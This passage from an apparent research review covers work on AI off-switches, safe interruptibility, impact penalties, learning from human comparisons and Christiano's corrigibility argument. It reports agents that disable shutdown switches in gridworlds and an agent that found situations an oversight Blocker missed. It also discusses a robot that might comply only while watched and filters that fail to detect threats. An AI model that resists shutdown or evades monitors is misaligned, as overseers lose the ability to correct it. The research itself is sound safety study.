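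"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests a "reward autoencoder", which would encourage an agent to act so that an observer can work out its goal. This might help an operator decide when to press the switch, but it would not ensure that the switch works.

### The off-switch game

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning treats a person and a robot as players in a game with a shared score, which reflects how well things turn out for the person. The robot starts by assigning probabilities to several possibilities for what the person wants, then learns more from what the person does.

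*The Oversight Game* (2025) identifies AssistanceZero (2025) as the first scalable approach to such games. AssistanceZero helped people in Minecraft, in a setting with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals.

The off-switch manuscript that the 2016 paper cites applied this idea to shutdown. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues published the analysis that November in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). In it, a robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

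Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −10. The person knows which value is correct.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad.

The robot therefore does best by waiting, and gains nothing by disabling the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this in general for a person who always chooses correctly. If *U* is the action's unknown value to the person, waiting beats the robot's next-best option by

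Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] · Pr(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] · Pr(*U* < 0) }.

The left-hand term is how much waiting gains over switching off, which is 6 in the example. The right-hand term is how much it gains over acting at once, which is 4. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

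This calculation doesn't include how much the action would change. If the values and probabilities are the same, the robot waits whether it is proposing to move a teacup or demolish a building. If instead the robot is certain that moving the teacup is worth +2, and believes the person will wrongly stop it one time in ten, waiting is worth 1.8, so the robot bypasses the person even though the action has almost no impact. The robot accepts shutdown in the game because it can learn about the person's preferences from their decision.

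For this to work, the robot has to connect the person's decision with the value of the action. Suppose it instead expects the switch to shut it down at random four times in ten. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which is less than the 2 it gets by acting at once, so it acts.

This also explains why reward uncertainty, the 2016 paper's remaining proposal against side effects, isn't enough on its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent that can't learn more about its reward behaves as if it knew the average. A box robot that thinks each box is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2 points acts as if each is worth 1, and blocks its switch so it can carry the seven remaining boxes. If it thinks boxes are more likely to do harm than good, it carries none, which is cautious, but it still isn't deferring to anyone. The proposal also needs a baseline to define what counts as a change,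 so it brings back the earlier problem.

### When the robot has reason not to wait

The robot's incentive to wait weakens as it becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the action is worth +10, acting at once is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9. The robot would therefore go ahead if asking reduced the payoff by more than 0.1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that asking does not reduce the payoff.

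People also make mistakes. Suppose the person makes the right choice with probability *r*, whether the action is good or bad. In the example, waiting is worth 10*r* − 4, which is better than acting only if *r* is above 0.6. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, a robot that thinks the action is probably good waits only if the person is more likely to be right than the robot is.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but it has the same trade-off. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool probably shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms the pattern when the person communicates preferences and the robot estimates their values from them. The robot never disables its switch if the person is fully rational, but otherwise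 it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

Too little uncertainty about what people want makes a robot hard to correct, but designers can't solve this by making it as uncertain as possible, because it then couldn't tell which actions are worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that raising the robot's uncertainty above what the evidence justifies reduces the value of its work, and that the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from. Carey showed that the robot's incentive to obey can also disappear if its model of people's preferences is wrong.

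Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also pointed out that the robot in their game can learn about the person's preferences only from the switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself. In the example, waiting is worth 4 if the person is right 80% of the time. Ignoring the person would be worth 6 if the robot could learn the action's true value from, say, the person's emails. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the lack of another source as a third condition for deference, alongside a well-calibrated robot and a sufficiently rational person.

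The game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption and finds that a robot can have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person who shares its goals. In the paper's example, an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

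| Operating system | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, since running the code is worth −1 on average, and a user with version 2.0 should agree. This policy averages 1 point. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs older code without asking and waits only when it has newer code. Older code can't do much harm, and only the assistant knows when the code is older.

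The assistant can always defer if the user knows everything it knows. But Garber and colleagues proved that in some cases, giving the user more information, or the assistant less, makes it best for the assistant to bypass the user more often.

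## What happened when side-effect penalties were tested against an off-switch?

In the most direct test, reported in *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), all six agents with impact penalties avoided ordinary damage, such as bumping into a person, but four disabled a switch that would have stopped them. Details of the penalty that had made no difference to ordinary damage determined which agents disabled the switch. The experiments used tiny worlds, and later results for larger agents cover damage but not shutdown.

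### Separate worlds for side effects and interruption

At DeepMind, Leike, Martic and colleagues, including Orseau, turned eight safety problems into small test worlds in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). Each world is a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells, and the agent moves one cell at a time. Four of the problems match ones from the 2016 paper: side effects, reward hacking, safe exploration and distributional shift. The 2016 paper's fifth problem, scalable oversight, is missing because it proved harder to build as a grid. Safe interruptibility, which "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had mentioned only in a parenthesis, has its own world.

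In every world, the agent sees and learns from a reward, while the experimenters keep a hidden performance score that reflects what they want. The two scores differ in the worlds for side effects and interruption, so an agent there can earn a very high reward and still get a low performance score.

In both worlds, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step, with a limit of 100 steps. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) reuses the two worlds and gives the scores for each route.

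In the side-effects world, a box blocks the agent's way. The quickest route pushes the box down into a corner, where nobody can get it out, and earns 45 points. A route two steps longer pushes it sideways, where the agent could still move it back, and earns 43. The hidden score subtracts 10 points for a box in a corner, which leaves 35 for the quick route and 43 for the longer one.

The off-switch world is a warehouse with a narrow corridor. In half of all episodes, entering a certain cell in the corridor freezes the agent until time runs out. A button elsewhere disables the off-switch. The direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 points if nothing stops the agent. The route via the button takes 12 steps and always earns 38.

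An agent that freezes loses a point for each of the 100 steps, so the direct route averages (42 − 100) / 2 = −29 points. Pressing the button therefore raises the average score by 67 points, while pushing the box into the corner raises the score by only 2. The hidden score excludes episodes in which the agent froze, so the direct route scores higher on it, 42 to 38.

### Why one agent pressed the button

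Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning programs, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world, without an impact penalty or any other safety mechanism. They used 20 random starts and discarded the worst quarter of the runs because A2C was unstable.

Both programs pushed the box into the corner. In the off-switch world, A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow didn't bother with it.

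This follows from how the two programs learn. A2C estimates how good a situation is from the rewards its own behaviour later produces. Half of its trips through the corridor end in a freeze, which lowers its estimate of the corridor and makes the button look useful. Rainbow is based on Q-learning, which Orseau and Armstrong had proved safely interruptible.

The freeze replaces the agent's chosen move, left, with a move up, which gets it nowhere. Rainbow correctly records that moving up achieved nothing. It estimates the value of moving left only from the episodes in which it did move left and went on to the goal, so it values the corridor as highly as it would if nobody ever interrupted it.

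This result depends on a slight change that Leike and colleagues had to make to Rainbow, so that it recorded the move it made instead of the move it had chosen. Without the change, moving left would presumably have seemed to fail half the time, and Rainbow would have had the same reason as A2C to press the button.

The same way of learning did harm in another of the worlds, where a flask of whisky gives the agent 5 points but makes 90% of its later moves random. Rainbow drank the whisky because it estimated its future rewards as if it would still walk straight to the goal. A version that used the Sarsa rule learned from the random moves it made after drinking, and went around the flask. People want an agent to be indifferent to losing control when they are the ones taking over, but that indifference is a weakness when something else interferes with its actions.

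Rainbow ignored the button but still wedged the box in the corner, which also shows that an agent can accept interruption without avoiding side effects. Testing whether an agent that avoids side effects would accept interruption requires an agent with an impact penalty.

### Two penalties and a double failure

Krakovna and colleagues compared several penalties in the box world and in an off-switch world that Turner and colleagues had designed. They defined relative reachability as

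*d*<sub>RR</sub> = (1/|S|) Σ<sub>s</sub> max( R(*b*; *s*) − R(*x*; *s*), 0 ).

Here *x* is the current state, *b* is the baseline state, and the sum runs over all |S| states of the world. R(*x*; *s*) measures how easily the agent can get from *x* to *s*, and is 0 if it can't get there. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. The "max" with 0 means that only losses of reachability count, but the formula can also use the absolute difference, so that gains count too.

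Attainable utility replaces states with a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random and need have nothing to do with the task:

*d*<sub>AU</sub> = (1/|R|) Σ<sub>r</sub> | V<sub>r</sub>(*b*) − V<sub>r</sub>(*x*) |.

V<sub>r</sub>(*x*) is the most of reward *r* that the agent could collect starting from *x*. Krakovna and colleagues also tested a version that counts only losses.

A cruder penalty, unreachability, measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. Its flaw is that any irreversible change brings the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred vases brings no larger penalty than breaking one.

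In the off-switch world, the switch ends the episode before the agent reaches its goal unless the agent disables the switch. The table gives the results for the inaction baseline, which is how the world would have been if the agent had done nothing throughout.

| Penalty | Box world | Off-switch world |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Pushes the box into the corner | Leaves the switch alone |
| Relative reachability, losses only | Keeps the box movable | Disables the switch |
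| Relative reachability, gains and losses | Keeps the box movable | Leaves the switch alone |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Keeps the box movable | Disables the switch |
| Attainable utility, gains and losses | Keeps the box movable | Leaves the switch alone |

Unreachability failed the side-effects test but passed the off-switch test, while the two measures that count only losses did the opposite. These results suggest that avoiding side effects and accepting shutdown are separate abilities.

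The losses-only penalties failed with the switch because, as with the box robot, disabling it only adds options compared with being off.

When the baseline was the starting state, the agent left the switch alone under every penalty. Krakovna and colleagues thought this was probably because disabling the switch is irreversible. They had no results for the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, because their way of calculating it didn't work in this world.

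### Turner's off-switch test

Turner had proposed whitelisting in 2018 as a way to stop agents from breaking vases. His next method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent this reward for taking action *a* in state *s*:

R<sub>AUP</sub>(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) − λ · Σ<sub>i</sub> | Q<sub>i</sub>(*s*, *a*) − Q<sub>i</sub>(*s*, ∅) | / Σ<sub>i</sub> Q<sub>i</sub>(*s*, ∅).

R is the task reward and ∅ means doing nothing. Q<sub>i</sub>(*s*, *a*) is how much of the *i*-th auxiliary reward the agent could still collect after taking action *a*. The fraction is the change in the agent's abilities as a share of the abilities it would have if it did nothing. Turner and colleagues used 30 random auxiliary rewards and set λ to 0.67, though five auxiliary rewards were enough.

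Turner and colleagues built five worlds. In one, called Correction, the agent earns 1 point for reaching its goal, but the episode ends after two steps unless it disables the off-switch by walking into it. A hidden score deducts 2 points for doing so. The description of the worlds lists disabling the switch as a side effect, alongside wedging a crate in a corner and bumping into a pacing human. In effect, Turner and colleagues treated shutdown as a side-effect problem and tested that view.

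| Agent | What it compares itself with | What it counts | Result in Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | Nothing | Nothing | Disables the switch |
| Full method | Doing nothing from now on | Gains and losses | Leaves it alone |
| Inaction version | Having done nothing from the start | Gains and losses | Leaves it alone |
| Starting-state version | The starting state | Gains and losses | Disables the switch |
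| Losses-only version | Doing nothing from now on | Losses | Disables the switch |
| Relative reachability | Having done nothing from the start | Losses | Disables the switch |
| Model-free version | Doing nothing for one step | Gains and losses | Disables the switch |

All six penalised agents passed the crate test and the human test, but only the full method passed in all five worlds. The inaction version failed in the world with a vase on a conveyor belt, because it rescued the vase and then put it back on the belt, where it would break.

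The two agents that counted only losses failed for the reason already given. The model-free version failed because it compared disabling the switch now with waiting just one step, after which the agent could still disable it. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 point for every step the agent stays on, and the discount is 0.996, as in the experiment. Staying on forever is then worth 1 / (1 − 0.996) = 250 points. An agent that disables the switch at once can collect all 250, and one that first waits a step can still collect 249. The difference is 1 point out of about 250, and the penalty comes to roughly 0.003, against a reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

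The full method avoids this by simulating nine steps. In the branch where the agent keeps doing nothing, the switch shuts it down and it loses every ability, so disabling the switch now carries a penalty of about λ. Reaching the goal also carries a penalty of about λ, because it ends the episode. Disabling the switch and finishing the task therefore scores roughly 1 − 2λ, or −0.34, so the agent does better by accepting shutdown and scoring 0.

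Without the simulation, the sum is closer to 1 − λ, which stays positive until λ exceeds 1. That fits Turner and colleagues' finding that the model-free and starting-state versions left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. But at that setting the agent never chose to finish its task in any of the worlds, so it had no reason to prevent itself from being switched off.

This may also explain why the two groups disagree about the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty weights, up to 300, and reported the best result for each penalty. Their weights aren't on the same scale as λ, so the two can't be compared directly, but a heavy enough penalty could have produced the same result.

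The baseline therefore explains only part of the outcome. The starting-state version failed, but the other two failures occurred with a sensible baseline and came from ignoring gains and from looking only one step ahead. A designer has to get all three choices right, and the tests with the crate and the pacing human don't reveal when one of them is wrong.

Turner and colleagues concluded that their method makes agents significantly easier to correct. They also pointed out that it avoids a weakness Carey had found in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which relies on a correct model of what people want. Both points are fair, but Correction is an easy test in several ways. The agents that passed it planned ahead with a perfect model of their world. The switch is also triggered on a fixed schedule regardless of the agent's behavior, so an idle agent would be shut off too. As the ten-box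 example showed, the inaction baseline gives the agent an incentive to resist shutdown when people press the switch in response to misbehavior, which is the case people worry about most.

The test also can't show whether an agent does its job until someone stops it. In Correction, an agent that accepts shutdown never reaches the goal, so one that did nothing would get the best possible result. The 2017 warehouse is better in this respect because half of its episodes run without interruption. But when Krakovna and colleagues looked at that world, the difference between counting losses and counting all changes disappeared. They note that interruption leaves the agent stuck there, while in Turner's world it ends the episode. Since the result depends on how the programmer represents "off", it is weak evidence about real switches.

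### Larger worlds, without a switch

Relative reachability in its exact form compares every state with every other, which is infeasible outside a small grid. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The paper concluded that both penalties needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds.

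Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) did some of that research within a year, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. Their agents earned reward in SafeLife for building or removing certain patterns, and the experimenters measured how much the agents disturbed other patterns that the reward ignored. SafeLife has billions of states, compared with dozens in the earlier worlds, but a single auxiliary reward was enough to reduce side effects. That reward came from a small network trained to compress the agent's view into one number.

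In the hardest task, where new cells kept appearing at random, the penalised agent earned 111% of the reward that an ordinary agent did, with 39% of the side effects. In another task the penalty removed only a quarter of the side effects, and in a third it removed 37% but lowered the agent's reward. When the experimenters raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving.

These experiments had no off-switch and no person to press one. The formula also compared each action with doing nothing for a single step, as the model-free version had done in 2019. So the version that worked at scale was the same one that had disabled the off-switch in the small world. The nine-step simulation that fixed the problem there requires a model of what will happen next, which is much harder to get in a world this chaotic.

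Turner's 2022 dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, offers the method as a way to reduce an agent's impact, but says that it presents no approach that reliably prevents agents from seeking power.

### Language models in the same worlds

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four language models on text versions of the 2017 worlds, without telling them what the goal was or what counted as safe.

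Qwen3-235B-Thinking got the best hidden score in the off-switch world, about 41, and the worst in the box world, about 23. It succeeded with the switch by accident. It mistook the interruption cell, marked with a letter I, for an item to collect, walked straight in, froze, and inferred that it must have picked the item up. GPT-4.1-mini scored about −46 in the off-switch world, but that isn't good evidence of resistance either, because episodes lasted at most 50 steps and a model that merely wandered would have scored −50.

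Gallego told the models how each world worked but not which actions were unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the 12-step route through the button and usually pushed the box into the corner as well. Nobody had told it that disabling the interruption was unwelcome, so using the button was a sensible solution to the problem as stated. Letting the model reflect on its reward between rounds didn't change its behavior.

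Gallego then added a one-bit warning whenever the model did something unsafe, and let it write rules for itself between rounds. Within three rounds of three attempts each, Claude typically took the safe route in both worlds. The results for Gemini 3 Flash in the off-switch world were too erratic to interpret. The warnings worked even when half of the harmless steps in the off-switch world also triggered false warnings.

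This is an encouraging way to teach a model to leave a button alone. It isn't evidence that a model that learns to be careful with boxes will also be careful with switches, because the designer had decided in advance that stepping on the button would trigger a warning, and the model wrote separate rules for each world.

### Impact penalties in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use impact penalties. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline for an agent that imagines the consequences of its actions, and it penalises only negative effects. If that means counting only losses, the penalty has the same design that led agents to disable the off-switch in 2019.

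*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that for language models, researchers have instead mostly tested finished models for side effects or added guards that block risky or irreversible actions. The tests show that the problem remains. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) ran 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. The figure was still 12.8% among runs that did what the user asked.

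Explicit penalties reduce damage but also make agents less willing to help. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that do favours for one another, some of which harm a team that isn't there to object. A penalty on such harm cut the share of harmful favours from 43.9% to 24.1% in cases designed as traps. The rate of favours also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. The designers had to specify the harm themselves, which a general impact measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

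The closest descendant of Turner's method is *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, which keeps the formula but changes what goes into it. A strong model proposes several actions, and weaker models score each one. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious default action. After each step, the system adjusts the weight of the penalty:

λ<sub>next</sub> = λ + η(loss − α),

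where α is the rate of violations that the designers will tolerate and η sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 10% and η at 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01, so λ holds steady when one step in ten goes wrong.

In a text adventure that tempts players to lie, steal and betray, the unpenalised model committed violations at 21.5% of steps. With a target of 10%, the rate fell to 10.9% and the average reward fell from 54 to 49. A harder test used a coding agent that sometimes had secret instructions to submit harmful work. A 5% target cut the rate of harmful submissions from 55% to 5%, but the share of tasks solved fell from 29% to 14.3%, little better than the cautious default's 12%.

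Here the penalty is applied outside the agent. The coding agent keeps whatever goals it has, and the system chooses among its proposals, whereas Turner's agents had a reason of their own to leave the switch alone when the formula was right. This filter could protect an off-switch only if the weaker models detected the threat. If they all gave an action that disabled the switch the same score as the cautious default, its penalty would be zero, and no value of λ would rule it out.

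## What did later research, and the authors themselves, make of correction and shutdown?

Within a year of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Christiano and Amodei had helped turn human correction into a working training method, which companies later used to train language models. Work on shutdown came more slowly, and consisted more of arguments and instructions than experiments. Christiano wrote an essay on it in 2017, and Schulman and Steinhardt co-wrote a 2021 list of research problems that mentions it in one sentence. Anthropic and OpenAI now give their models written instructions to accept human oversight, but these are company documents and don't show what any one of the six authors thinks.

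### Learning from comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addressed tasks whose reward nobody knows how to write down, such as scrambling an egg. People may be unable even to demonstrate such a task, but they can usually recognise a good attempt. Christiano and Amodei, both at OpenAI by then, did the work with four co-authors, three of them at DeepMind.

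The agent here never sees its true reward, whereas in the semi-supervised reinforcement learning proposed in the 2016 paper it sees that reward for a few episodes. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them. A reward predictor learns to score each moment in a way that would explain these choices. Meanwhile, the agent uses an ordinary learning algorithm to maximise the predicted reward, and its practice produces new clips for the person to judge.

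The predictor assumes that people usually choose the clip with more reward in it, but not always:

P(A preferred to B) = e<sup>R(A)</sup> / (e<sup>R(A)</sup> + e<sup>R(B)</sup>)

R(A) is the predicted reward summed over clip A. If A is worth 1 point more than clip B, people should choose it about 73% of the time, and if it is worth 3 points more, about 95% of the time. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the odds of a win. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, since raters make mistakes even when the right choice is obvious. They asked for comparisons rather than scores because people gave comparisons more consistently.

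On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as an ordinary learner that received the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, which used 5,500 comparisons each. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than the ordinary learner because people gave it credit for getting closer to the cars ahead, even before it passed any.

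The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which they had no reward function. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

The 2016 paper had treated human judgement as scarce, but these tasks needed little of it. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so a whole experiment needed between half an hour and five hours of human work. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari game required about $36 of labour at the US minimum wage and about $25 of computing. They concluded that reducing the labour further would bring little benefit. But a stranger can judge these tasks in seconds, whereas the cleaning robot in the 2016 paper might need a three-hour inspection. Quick comparisons of short clips don't help much with that.

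One test by Christiano and colleagues bears on another proposal from 2016, to train a reward function in advance and then freeze it so that the agent can't influence it. They collected all the comparisons at the beginning and none afterwards. The predictor then captured only part of the true reward, and agents that maximised that part sometimes behaved bizarrely. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. The researchers concluded that people have to keep giving feedback throughout training. A frozen reward function might be safe from tampering, but people couldn't use feedback to correct behaviour like the Pong agent's.

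So the method depends on continued correction, but nothing in it makes an agent accept correction. The experiments couldn't have tested whether an agent would accept it, because the agents had no way to reach the people judging them. The researchers had also removed the signals that mark the end of an episode, because a game that ends when the player dies reveals something about the task. Without those signals, the agents couldn't learn that they were ever stopped.

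Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the approach behind the off-switch game. But their agent seems to lack the reason to defer to people that matters in that game. They trained several reward predictors and used the disagreements among them to decide which clips to show people. The agent's reward is just the average prediction, so disagreement among the predictors gives it no reason to wait for a person's decision.

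### Blocking dangerous actions

Comparisons reach an agent after it has acted, which is too late if a single mistake would be a disaster. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested having a person step in before the agent acts, and measured how many checks this took. The 2016 paper had discussed this idea under safe exploration and raised the concern that it would take too many.

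In their scheme, a person sees each action the agent proposes. If the action would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one and the agent loses points. A second program, the Blocker, learns to imitate the person's decisions and then takes over permanently. Two of the researchers watched each game for about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down so that they could keep up.

Nothing in an Atari game is really a catastrophe, so the researchers had to declare some outcomes off limits. They chose ones a player can avoid at the last moment.

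| Game | Outcome they ruled out | Result with the person and then the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | It never happened |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | It never happened |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | It fell from 5 to 0.1 times per 1,000 frames |

With no oversight, agents did the forbidden thing more than 10,000 times in each game.

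Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that lost points for causing a catastrophe but were not blocked from causing one. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain. These agents had far fewer catastrophes, but they never stopped having them. In Pong, this was because the agents forgot what they had learned. Once an agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it had no recent experience of the penalty, and it gradually became more likely to go there until it tried again. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing the forbidden move varied between one in a billion and 30%. The attempts stopped completely only when the researchers switched off learning and removed all randomness from the agent's choices.

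This is a good argument for a safeguard that doesn't depend on what the agent has learned. In Pong, the Blocker worked on agents it hadn't been trained on, including one the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

Road Runner went less well. Agents in this game can earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of Level 1 than by playing Level 2. An early Blocker stopped the usual version of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it, in a position that looked unlike anything in the Blocker's training data. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in their 20,000 training examples, which cut deaths by a factor of 20. By trying things at random and repeating what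 earned points, the agent had in effect searched for situations the Blocker failed to catch, without any intent to deceive.

Orseau and Armstrong wanted an agent to learn nothing from its interruptions, whereas Saunders and colleagues penalised their agent for each one so that it would stop proposing dangerous actions. Both aims make sense in their own settings. The warehouse robot is interrupted because of rain, which isn't its fault, but an agent that keeps steering towards a cliff should learn not to. However, an agent can avoid the penalty either by behaving well or by doing harm that the Blocker doesn't recognise.

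The main limit was human time, which Saunders and colleagues estimated with a simple formula:

hours of watching = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 examples, which comes to a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to behave, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe. Had the researchers started with an agent like that, the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days, because a well-behaved agent provides very few examples of the behaviour the Blocker has to recognise. For Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent might need 100 million frames just to find all the ledges it could fall from, the researchers estimated at least a year of watching.

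They suggested having agents look for catastrophes early on, or calling the person back only when the agent approaches something unfamiliar. They acknowledged that whatever decides when to call must never miss a new kind of danger. The 2016 paper had not resolved the same difficulty.

### From games to language models

Of the two methods, learning from comparisons spread much further. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) built a research agenda around learned rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) cites later steps, including a 2020 paper on summarising text, co-written by Amodei and Christiano, and a subsequent one on training language models to follow instructions. People compare two answers to the same request instead of two clips of a game, and a reward model learns from their choices. The language model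 then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This became the standard way to turn a program that continues text into an assistant. By 2026, machines had taken over part of the judging. Fortune (2026) describes how Anthropic's models critique and revise their own answers against written principles, so that training doesn't rely solely on human feedback. Robotics has moved in the same direction. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned program decides when to interrupt a robot, what it should do instead and when to hand control back, while a person stays ready to take over as a last resort.

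### Christiano's argument that a helpful agent would stay correctable

Christiano posted his essay *Corrigibility* on 10 June 2017, the same month the paper on human preferences appeared. He took the term from earlier work by Soares and others but used it in the broadest sense he could, so that respecting an off-switch is one narrow case. He defined a corrigible system as one that helps people find out whether they built the right AI, fix their mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in effective control.

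His argument concerns what he called an act-based agent, which acts on its overseer's short-term preferences. One example is the approval-directed agent he had described earlier, which picks the action its overseer would rate most highly. An overseer also has preferences about the agent's own conduct, and someone who presses an off button presumably wants the agent to turn off. The agent turns off, he wrote, "because that's what the overseer prefers". The press doesn't have to be evidence about anything else, as it does in the off-switch game, and the agent doesn't need "delicately balanced incentives", which sounds like a reference to utility indifference.

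When the box-carrying robot was 99% confident that its boxes were harmless, it had reason to keep going even after the operator reached for the switch. An act-based robot has the easier task of judging whether the operator wants it to stop now. The reach for the switch makes that almost certain, even if the robot is completely wrong about the boxes.

Christiano thought this made his approach more robust than one in which the agent cooperates only because it shares people's long-term values. If such an agent were slightly wrong about those values, it and its overseer could become adversaries. He named cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as an approach with this weakness, and Carey later worked out examples of the problem.

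Christiano also disagreed with the starting point of Soares and colleagues, who claimed that almost all rational agents have reason to protect their preferences from change and looked for a way to remove that reason. He replied that an act-based agent is an exception, because its overseer has views about whether it should protect itself. He expected such agents to be typical of powerful AI, and thought the exception was "very easy to implement in 2017".

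Christiano thought that an agent could predict, without an accurate model of its overseer, that the overseer wants it to stop when they press the button and doesn't want it to lie to them. Yudkowsky had suggested that such predictions seem easy only from a human point of view. Christiano answered that, for any kind of mind, working out whether a plan would mislead somebody is easier than coming up with a plan that does. He added that a more capable agent should get better at these predictions, so a system that is good enough today would have successors at least as good.

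The essay's other main claim is that corrigibility tends to reinforce itself. An agent with only a rough idea of what its overseer wants can still tell that the overseer would like that idea to be more accurate, so it would help to correct its own errors. If it built another agent, it would try to give that agent the overseer's preferences, not its own distorted version of them. Christiano called this a "basin of attraction" and compared it to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than balancing on a beam. In his view, designers would only have to get an AI's values close enough to right for correction to fix the remaining errors.

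Christiano called the essay "rambling" and conceded that its argument wasn't formal and that some small changes to a mind would surely throw it out of the basin. His most important concession was that learned corrigibility can fail in unfamiliar conditions, like anything else an agent learns, so it can't be the protection against such failures. Yudkowsky had a similar worry, that an AI might seem corrigible while it was less intelligent than people, then apply the same principle in some extreme way once it was smarter. Christiano disagreed because he expected corrigibility to influence how the agent reasons, rather than be a rule that it looks up and reinterprets. The disagreement seems to depend on what training puts inside a system, which neither of them could check in 2017.

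The argument also depends heavily on the word "benign". Christiano defines a benign agent as one that acts in accordance with people's preferences, so almost by definition it stops when people want it to. The hard part is building such an agent. The method he helped publish that month instead trains agents to maximise predicted reward over a whole run of behaviour, which gives them the usual reason to avoid being stopped early.

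Comparisons could teach such an agent to leave its switch alone, but this is harder than it seems. Suppose each box is worth 1 point on the reward predictor's scale, so that blocking the switch after the third box gains the robot 7 points. Raters see pairs of clips that are identical except that in one the robot pushes the operator's hand away. If they prefer the other clip 99 times out of 100, the formula gives blocking a penalty of about 4.6 points (the natural logarithm of 99), which is less than the 7 points gained. Raters would have to prefer the other clip by more than 1,000 to 1 for the penalty to exceed the gain. But a two-second clip shows the push and not the seven boxes that follow, so raters never weigh one against the other. Longer clips would help, but they wouldn't show why a robot left the switch alone, and a robot that does so only while people are watching would earn the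 same ratings.

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) goes further than Christiano and proposes training models only for corrigibility. Training would reward, among other things, a model's willingness to shut itself down. Harms, who works at MIRI, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that other approaches treat corrigibility as a constraint on some further goal, such as making the world good, and that this goal gives an AI reasons to resist shutdown. Harms also said that essentially no empirical work had followed, with no benchmarks or training runs, so the proposal is for now as untested as Christiano's basin.

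### The problem list of 2021

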